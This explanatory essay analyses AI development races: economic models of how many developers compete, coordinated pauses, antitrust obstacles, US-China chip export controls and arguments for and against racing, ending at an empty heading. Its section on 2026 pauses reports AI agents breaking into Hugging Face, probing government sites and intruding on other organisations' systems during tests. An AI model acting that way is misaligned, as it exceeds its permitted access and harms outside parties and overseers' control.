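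Polborn (2025) found a stronger reversal in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a year before co-writing *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In the model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful, but if any developer's restrictions are looser than an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Only the least careful developer affects the danger, so a developer that is more careful than its rivals loses ground without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, and how loose depends on the preferences of the most reckless one.

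In the safest outcome that competition allows, they stop loosening roughly where 1 per cent more looseness would reduce everyone's chance of survival by

α(N − 1)w / N(N + w) per cent

Here α is how strongly the contest favours the best product, and w is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. With α at 1 and w at 0.1, the result is 0.024 per cent for two developers and 0.016 per cent for five. For a single developer it is zero, meaning the developer takes no risk. Two is the worst number because a small advantage is more likely to decide a contest between two developers than among five.

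This depends on the prize being small compared with the catastrophe. If w is above 1, the expression peaks at three developers or more. The contest part of Gan's second version contains the same expression with w equal to 3, and it peaks at exactly three developers. Much of the disagreement between Gan and Polborn therefore comes from their assumptions about the size of the prize and whether a new developer adds danger.

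| Model | Assumption that matters most | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Only the winner's safety matters, and safety lowers its score | Usually more danger |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms share a fixed pool of resources | More speed and more danger |
| Gan, main version | Each developer has its own compute, and total danger at a given speed is fixed | Each races harder |
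| Gan, second version | Each developer adds its own danger | Each slows a little beyond three, but total risk rises |
| Polborn | Only the least careful developer matters | Less danger beyond two, if the prize is small |

The assumption about resources matters most for mergers. A fixed pool of compute is reasonable in the short run, when chip makers can produce only so many chips, but less so over several years, because developers can pay suppliers to build more. Gan instead gives every developer the same compute, however many developers there are. Going from three developers to two therefore removes a third of the industry's compute, whereas a merger would leave the total unchanged and give the merged developer twice as much. By Gan's formula, doubling a developer's compute makes its capability research about 40 per cent faster at the same research share, so a merger would probably improve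 safety less than the fall from 75 to 53 per cent suggests.

### Pledges, publication and audits

A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every developer. If one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of its compute, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about 27 per cent of the improvement from a rule that binds all three. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last either, since each would gain by speeding up again. In this model, the developers choose their research shares once for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks the pledge.

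Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a firm that can commit itself credibly, because in their model its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down after a small act of restraint only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of developers. The threshold is three times that amount with three developers and eight times with four. Gan sets the prize at three times the amount, so a race of three is exactly at the threshold, while in a race of four the others would speed up.

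Publishing research could slow the race without a rule. If every developer published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier. Nobody could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. The hazard externality would also disappear. In the example where V is 0.6 per cent, if one developer cuts its research enough to delay the shared frontier by a third of a month, the hazard falls by 0.2 points, as before. But the developer now loses only that third of a month, worth 0.08 per cent instead of 0.25. Slowing down is now worthwhile, and the developers slow to the pace a common rule would set.

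Real publication falls well short of this. A developer that delays publication gains a temporary lead, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. The best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by months, and publishing a model's parameters doesn't reveal all the research behind it. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

Gan's model gives less reason for optimism about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so developers in the model gain as much as before from hurrying. Audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort. If every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though they would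 also speed up by putting all their other compute into capability research. The same safety effort under a common rule would reduce it to about 4 per cent. A 21-point reduction is worth having, but it assumes a fivefold increase in safety effort, and the model provides no evidence on whether audits would produce one.

### Competing on reliability

In these models, developers get no commercial reward for being safer than their rivals. In practice, a company whose AI agent deletes a customer's files may lose that customer to a company with a safer agent. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several reasons for firms to invest in safety. Customers pay more for safe products, accidents damage a firm's reputation, and courts and regulators can penalise the firm. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but liability and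 regulation keep them from competing by selling untested medicines.

A monopolist would have less reason to worry about losing customers. Askell and colleagues note that a company that could keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to be safe, though it would still have some. It might also face less scrutiny. Regulators can compare one developer's claims about safety with another's, and rivals have a motive to point out each other's failures. Nobody could make those comparisons if there were only one developer. (What it might do with its power is a separate problem.)

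Competition on reliability best prevents failures that are common, visible and harmful to the buyer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but that firms neglect research into possible catastrophes. It cites a growing number of reports that leading firms are rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

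Customers can't learn about an unprecedented catastrophe from experience, and most of its victims wouldn't be customers. A developer also can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion. Work on reliability may still help prevent a catastrophe, since some methods that make a model follow instructions could also make it easier to control.

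A monopolist isn't necessarily careful either, because of the same gap between social and private losses. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI that may turn out to be unsafe. They show that a monopolist's incentives match society's only when the ratio of the harm it wouldn't have to pay for to the harm it would equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm and the firm would have to pay $20 billion. The remaining $80 billion is four times what the firm would pay, so if consumers gain only twice as much as the firm earns, it has an incentive to release its product too soon.

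Adding a second firm can lead to releases that are too early or too late. If the first to release gains a large advantage, both may release too early. But if one firm's release would reveal whether the other's technology is safe, each may wait for the other to take the risk. Choi and colleagues find that firms are more likely to rush when the first-mover advantage is large and the two technologies are similar.

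The length of the race may matter as much as the number of rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled developers that earn something at each step and a large prize at the end. Unsafe developers moved faster but risked a setback that wiped out their gains. When they were 1.5 times as fast as safe developers and the prize was close, unsafe development spread unless the risk of a setback exceeded 78 per cent. Yet developers as a group did better by being safe once that risk exceeded 33 per cent. When the prize was far away, income along the way mattered more and safe developers usually did better. The results were similar with two competitors or several. If AGI is many years off, competition for today's customers could therefore encourage care, but developers may neglect safety once they believe the prize is close.

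## Can rival developers slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down. If both men meant what they said, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would slow down if he were sure the other would too.

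In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from those remarks and ask what would make two such firms stop. Unlike the developers in Gan's model, these firms can react to each other. Both advance at the same steady speed, and each decides at every moment whether to stop for good.

### When would two firms stop?

Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing also risks a catastrophe that would wipe out both firms' profits. That risk depends only on the leader's level of technology, not on how close the other firm is, and it ends once both firms stop advancing.

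Suppose both firms have reached level t, and one of them considers going on alone while the other stays put. Going on raises its profit at a proportional rate g(t), but exposes everything it has to the hazard λ(t). It prefers to stop once

g(t) ≤ λ(t)

For example, if another month of development would permanently raise profit by 2 per cent and carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the firm keeps developing. It stops when the monthly risk reaches 2 per cent.

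Fudenberg and Koh prove that two rational firms never go past the first level at which this condition holds, provided that each sees immediately when the other stops. If one firm stops there, its rival stops too, because a lead is no longer worth the risk. The first firm can predict this, so it can stop without fear of falling behind.

This cap can still be very high. In one of their examples, taking their unit of time as a year, a firm that advances alone increases its profit at a rate of 80 per cent a year. Of that, 30 points come from a better product and 50 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent a year and grows at a continuous rate of 40 per cent a year. The firms stop when it reaches 80 per cent, after about three and a half years. By then, there is a 78 per cent chance that the catastrophe has happened.

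A common rule would work much better for both firms. When they advance together, neither takes customers from the other, so each gains only the 30 per cent. A rule that maximised their joint profit would stop them after about one year, when the chance of catastrophe is 22 per cent. They can't reach that result by watching each other, because at that point a firm that carried on alone would gain 80 per cent a year against a hazard of 30 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a race can end too late even when the firms have good information.

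The cap also depends on the danger disappearing when development stops. A model could remain dangerous for as long as people used it, or until someone stole it. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard persists, a firm compares its gain with how fast the hazard is growing, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. In the example above, that ratio never reaches 40 per cent, so a firm that could gain 80 per cent would never stop, because it already faces so much danger that it has little left to protect.

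### Slow news and distrust

In practice, a firm would need time to find out that its rival had stopped, and it would keep advancing in the meantime. The firm that stopped first would lose business while the danger continued. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worthwhile, and both firms may race until the catastrophe happens.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a race already so dangerous that both firms would be better off stopping immediately. A firm's own progress raises its profit at 50 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 per cent, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The hazard rate is 100 per cent a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a year. With these values, a firm that learned its rival had stopped would stop too, because a lead would not be worth the risk. Two rational firms can therefore race forever only if news of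 a stop takes more than 15 years, on average, to reach the other firm.

That delay is so long because the firms have so much to gain from stopping. Each can expect profits worth ten times its current annual profit if both stop, but only about 1.2 times if they race on. Even a small chance that the rival will notice in time therefore makes stopping worthwhile. With a hazard only just above 50 per cent, the critical delay would still be about five years. AI developers usually learn about one another's progress much sooner than that, so delays in detection alone are probably not enough to sustain an endless race.

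Each firm would like the other to stop first, because it could then gain a little ground before following. Both may therefore continue past the cap. The faster each firm learns what the other is doing, the smaller this problem is, and when the delay is short, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to it.

Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might keep going whatever happens. Trust is then the probability that the rival is rational and would stop when stopping is in its interest. The table uses the same values as before, with an average delay of two years before a firm notices that its rival has stopped.

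| Trust | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Always race until the catastrophe |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Either stop together at once or race until the catastrophe |
| Above 17.4% | Usually stop; at 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms never do is at most 4.4% |

When trust between firms is intermediate, a firm won't stop first, but it will stop on a given date if it expects its rival to stop then too. Choosing a date could therefore be enough to end the race, even if the firms learn nothing new about each other.

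The low thresholds are reassuring only if both firms are rational. In this model, catastrophe is certain if either firm is the type that never stops. Even if each firm independently has a 90 per cent chance of being rational, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one isn't.

Faster news can also make things worse. At a trust level of about 8 per cent, rational firms can stop together if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive. If it takes 7 to 28 months, they always race to the end, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the firms can coordinate again. Better monitoring helps most when it is very fast or when the firms already trust each other.

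All these results assume that stopping is permanent, but developers can resume training whenever they like. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of resuming could lead firms to stop earlier, but could also sustain a race beyond the cap.

### What people did in an experiment

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms calculate perfectly, but people may not. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as companies in a technological race. In each round, each player chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

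Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round, but a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average player made unsafe moves 55.8 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent at 90. The share was higher, at 64.0 per cent, when the maximum was 10 per cent, but the researchers added that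 group only after seeing how the first participants behaved.

The rules help to explain why a higher maximum risk made little difference. In a nine-round race, which is the expected length, two players who always move safely tie and earn 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe move and the other doesn't respond, the unsafe player wins outright. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that player's chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, and their expected earnings rise to about 99 points. A little unsafe play was therefore very profitable in every group.

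The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found in the data was that players copied each other. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. At that ratio, a player with a 45 per cent chance of moving unsafely after a rival's safe move would have a 66 per cent chance after an unsafe one. But in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

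The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A one-step lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of an unsafe move, but only when both players had just moved safely. That result was significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just moved unsafely against a safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to move unsafely again. The rules also encouraged losing players to take risks, because losers could not suffer a setback. A real developer that fell behind and cut corners would not be protected from a catastrophe it caused.

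If players really do copy each other, copying could support a pause as well as a race, since they also tended to answer safe moves with safe ones. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns don't establish cause and effect. The experiment also had no shared catastrophe, so it can't test whether people would stop for the reasons in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anonymous players competing for £2 may behave differently from executives who answer to a board and investors.

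### Pauses and promises in 2026

Developers paused several times in 2026, mainly because something had gone wrong in their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the company suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

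In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a developer will sometimes accept a delay without any promise from its rivals. But OpenAI made resuming conditional on its own safeguards, not on what Anthropic or Google did. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether developers would hold back for months to keep an agreement, particularly if their own models seemed under control.

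Anthropic had already moved away from a policy of pausing development on its own. In February, it dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles the reasoning in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm is reluctant to stop if its rival is likely to continue.

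In July, senior employees at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, in a statement quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They called for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

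Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* summarises a more detailed plan that Amodei proposed on 12 September. Frontier developers would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. With government help, the developers would also agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei thought the easiest international agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing development from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make it much safer.

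Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Evaluators inside both companies could quickly tell each company if the other had stopped, but only if they were allowed to report it. Neither company promised to slow down, so the evaluators did not yet have an agreed pause to monitor.

The White House Accord of 29 September also set no limit on the speed of AI development, so in Gan's model it leaves the incentive to hurry unchanged. Its signatories promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but nobody can enforce those promises in court.

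Model releases since then show no sign of a joint slowdown. Google and Anthropic had both released stronger models by the end of November. They may have done much of the work on those models before September, so releases in 2027 will be a better test. Anthropic also has a financial reason to keep going, since a pause would not cancel the payments it has promised for compute. It could use idle training chips to serve customers, but only if enough of them were content with the existing models.

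### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Smaller developers say a slowdown would mainly benefit the companies calling for it. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-model developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the strongest model at that moment would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that rivals that can no longer compete on quality may have to sell to an incumbent or close.

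Bellamy is right that a freeze keeping every developer where it is would end the frequent changes in which model leads. His argument is much weaker against a cap on how capable the most advanced models may become. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at a fixed level, Bellamy's institute would catch up with them in about six months at its present pace.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, risk depends only on the leader's level, so followers could catch up without adding to it. But Fudenberg and Koh also consider the possibility that a second firm close to the frontier adds almost as much danger as the first. In that case, a rule that protected the leaders' position could be safer, and safety and competition would conflict.

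A voluntary cap is harder to obtain, because the leaders would give up an advantage that cost them billions of dollars. Which policy a leader supports is therefore a rough test of its motives. A leader that supports a freeze on everybody may just be protecting its business, but supporting a cap while others catch up means accepting a real loss.

Even a well-designed cap wouldn't make competition equal. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most "compute, capital, and distribution". A follower could match the leaders' models under a cap and still have fewer chips to run them on and fewer ways to reach customers. Frosst's objection also concerns who would write the rules. The leaders would be tempted to choose limits that hurt newcomers more than themselves, which is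 a good reason not to let them design the cap.

### Could an agreement be illegal?

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his plan, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

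Much of the plaintiffs' case rests on Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all publicly supporting Amodei on 12 September. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs also see the July statement as an early stage of the coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026).

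The public statements are weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. He didn't name a date, a speed or a limit on training. Unless the plaintiffs find private messages that go further, the companies can argue that they merely expressed similar opinions.

A definite agreement would be much riskier legally, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the court did not accept this as a justification for suppressing competition. AI developers could argue that their case is different because of the scale of the possible harm, but they would be taking a considerable risk.

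Antitrust law makes it harder for rival developers to coordinate a slowdown. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to expect each other to stop on the same date. Real developers could create that expectation by agreeing on a date, but the agreement would give an antitrust plaintiff the evidence it needs. Vague public statements are legally safer, but they give rivals little reason to believe that anyone will stop.

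Amodei anticipated this difficulty and suggested that the government could mediate talks between developers or at least issue "a narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, according to the version of Huamani's report in the *Los Angeles Times* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. His reply is reasonable for admitting evaluators, which each company can do separately, but much less so for a joint limit on speed.

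A waiver would only allow developers to make an agreement, and each could still break it. A law imposing a common rule would bind all developers in its jurisdiction without requiring a private deal between them. The main obstacle in the United States is political, since NPR describes President Trump as the loudest opponent of a slowdown.

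## Does rivalry between states narrow the field further?

A common rule made in Washington would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. Governments therefore care how many developers there are and where they are based. A government that fears falling behind may subsidize a developer that the market would not support, or try to make development more expensive for its rival.

### Money, power, land and contracts

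China's National Venture Capital Guidance Fund is worth about $138 billion, according to King's College London, and has to cover chips and quantum computing as well as AI. Provincial governments and state-owned companies run more funds. By comparison, the five largest American cloud and technology companies invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chinese subsidies are therefore more likely to keep several trailing developers in business than to fund a leading one.

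China also has plenty of power. It has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and TIME describes chips, not electricity, as the bottleneck for China's AI developers. But cheap power does little to reduce a data centre's total cost, because most of the money is spent before the site starts running. Halving a typical site's operating costs for five years would save only about 5 per cent of the total. Quick access to power and land matters more because it lets a developer start sooner. In July 2025, the US Department of Energy chose four federal sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres.

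Military contracts have been small compared with spending on compute. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The full $200 million would pay for about two days of compute at Anthropic's current rate of spending. The contracts also went to companies already at or near the frontier, so they did not help new developers enter the field.

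### What the United States now restricts

The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024. Its policy has since been less consistent. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The conditions included independent testing, a 25 per cent tariff and a limit on shipments of half the quantity sold for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

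Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in a single quarter. On 17 November 2026 it announced that it had stopped these sales but gave no reason. The US government still bans sales of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports. Beijing has also been limiting imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

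Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule will stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipments. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

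That is a low limit for a frontier developer. The official training of DeepSeek's V3 would have taken 750 similar chips about five months, and newer models need far more. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so developers can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

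How strict the rule is will depend on those licences. BIS will decide case by case, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't explained what it will consider. The rule also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users see on shopping sites and social media.

### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

The controls have held back Chinese chipmaking. Huawei's most powerful chip has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the chip fast enough to keep it working. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese chips also come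 with buggy, poorly documented software, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

Chinese developers have gained access to quite a lot of restricted chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers used banned Blackwell chips for their latest models, but his claim rests on one person's research, posted on social media.

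Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, and never by more than 14, according to Epoch AI. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that limits on chipmaking tools worked much better than limits on chips, and that the chip limits did not prevent competitive models but may make it harder to serve them to many users. Nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without controls. Chinese developers also obtained so many American chips anyway that it is hard to infer from the record so far what strict enforcement would do.

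The chip shortage pushed Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits of the time. Some commentators cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* think the controls may even be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing this efficiency. But Brookings points out that Chinese developers also have worse domestic chips and much less capital than American developers, so they would have had to economise anyway.

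Using less compute doesn't necessarily close the gap either. Suppose the controls triple the price of compute for a Chinese developer, whose engineers respond by halving the amount they need. A model that would have cost $100 million now costs $150 million. If the developer publishes its methods, an American rival can train the same model for $50 million, a third of what the Chinese developer pays. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

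The controls are probably one reason why no Chinese developer is at the frontier, but at least four are close behind. The controls may also have increased the number of organisations that can use near-frontier models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how China, short of chips, has organised its AI industry around open models and rapid deployment. Limits on chips can delay the next Chinese model, but as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes, they can't stop a developer from publishing one it has already trained.

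### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for an American lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI that can do AI research to produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a few years. In his view, the first state to build it could gain a military advantage as decisive as the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He thinks China will try to build it whatever the United States does, partly by stealing research from poorly protected American laboratories.

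Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would make development safer. A country two years ahead could spend some of that time making superintelligence controllable, whereas a country two months ahead could not spare the time. He therefore wants much better security at the laboratories and wants the largest data centres built on American soil, and he expects the government to take over the effort eventually. Once it was safely ahead, the United States could offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build dangerous systems.

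US officials usually make a simpler argument about keeping the lead. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

People who want the United States to win still disagree about selling chips to China. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 sales in January by saying they would strengthen the American technology industry. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Huang's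 argument is much weaker if McGuire is right, because China would have no good substitute for the chips the United States withholds.

### The case against

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence might give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this prospect makes racing self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to attack before the leader finished. Haste would also make it more likely that nobody could control the system. If the project succeeded, a small group inside the winning state would hold enough power to threaten its democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it believes the other will too.

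*Against racing to AGI* instead argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing would increase the risk of nuclear conflict and leave safety researchers less able to do useful work. They also point out that an agreement by both sides not to build AGI could achieve the main aim of racing, which is to prevent a rival from dominating.

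These two objections are stronger together. If AGI would be decisive, a rival has a reason to attack, and if it would not, there is less reason to hurry. An advocate of racing can reply that the rival might not foresee a decisive advantage in time to attack. But that would require keeping the project secret, which is difficult when a single data centre uses a gigawatt of electricity.

### A payoff example

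Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 1. Any racing carries a probability p of a disaster that leaves both states with 0, so the expected payoffs when either state races are the 10, 5 and 1 above multiplied by 1 − p.

| This state | Its rival | Expected payoff | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.5 |
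|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Holds back | 10(1 − p) | 8 | 5 |
| Holds back | Races | 1(1 − p) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Races | Races | 5(1 − p) | 4 | 2.5 |

If the rival races, racing is better at any p below 1, because its payoff is five times that of holding back. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 10(1 − p) is more than 6, which means p is below 0.4. Below 0.4, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. Above 0.4, mutual restraint becomes a Nash equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one too, however great the danger.

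Which of the two happens depends on trust. A state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above

2(1 − p) / 3p

At p = 0.5 a government needs to be 67 per cent sure, and at p = 0.8 only 17 per cent. Convincing a government that AGI is dangerous therefore makes it less keen to race and also reduces the trust it needs before it will stop.

The two camps would put different numbers in the table. Aschenbrenner's most important change would be to p, because he thinks a state with a long lead can be careful. If a lone racer faced a risk of 0.2 and two close rivals a risk of 0.5, racing alone would be worth 8, and both states would race whatever the other did. His view that losing would be terrible has less effect on the result. Even if losing were as bad as a disaster, the trust needed at p = 0.5 would rise only from 67 to 71 per cent.

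Katzke and Futerman would raise p and lower the 10, to account for an attack by the rival and the damage to democracy at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would also lower the 10, because they doubt that winning is decisive. If it were 7, holding back would be the best response to a rival's restraint whenever p was above about 14 per cent. Both camps also need to judge whether a state can expect the 6. A state that can't check what its rival is doing may expect to get 1 instead, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that export controls provide no way to verify how buyers use chips after a sale.

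### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence instead of racing freely or trusting a rival. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks on the training run and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a huge government project in the desert would be a poor way to win, because it would be easy to find and hit.

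In the payoff example, suppose sabotage succeeds half the time and leaves the racing state with 1. Racing alone is then worth an average of 5.5 before counting the risk of disaster, so it is worse than mutual restraint even when p is zero. The example leaves out the separate risk that sabotage starts a war between nuclear powers.

Deterrence also needs a clear threshold that both sides can observe. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A government could mistake ordinary commercial development for a bid for dominance, or miss a breakthrough that needed little extra compute. Repeated cyberattacks might only delay a project and make its owner more determined to finish it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for carefully designed deterrence only as a possible addition to cooperation.

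### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

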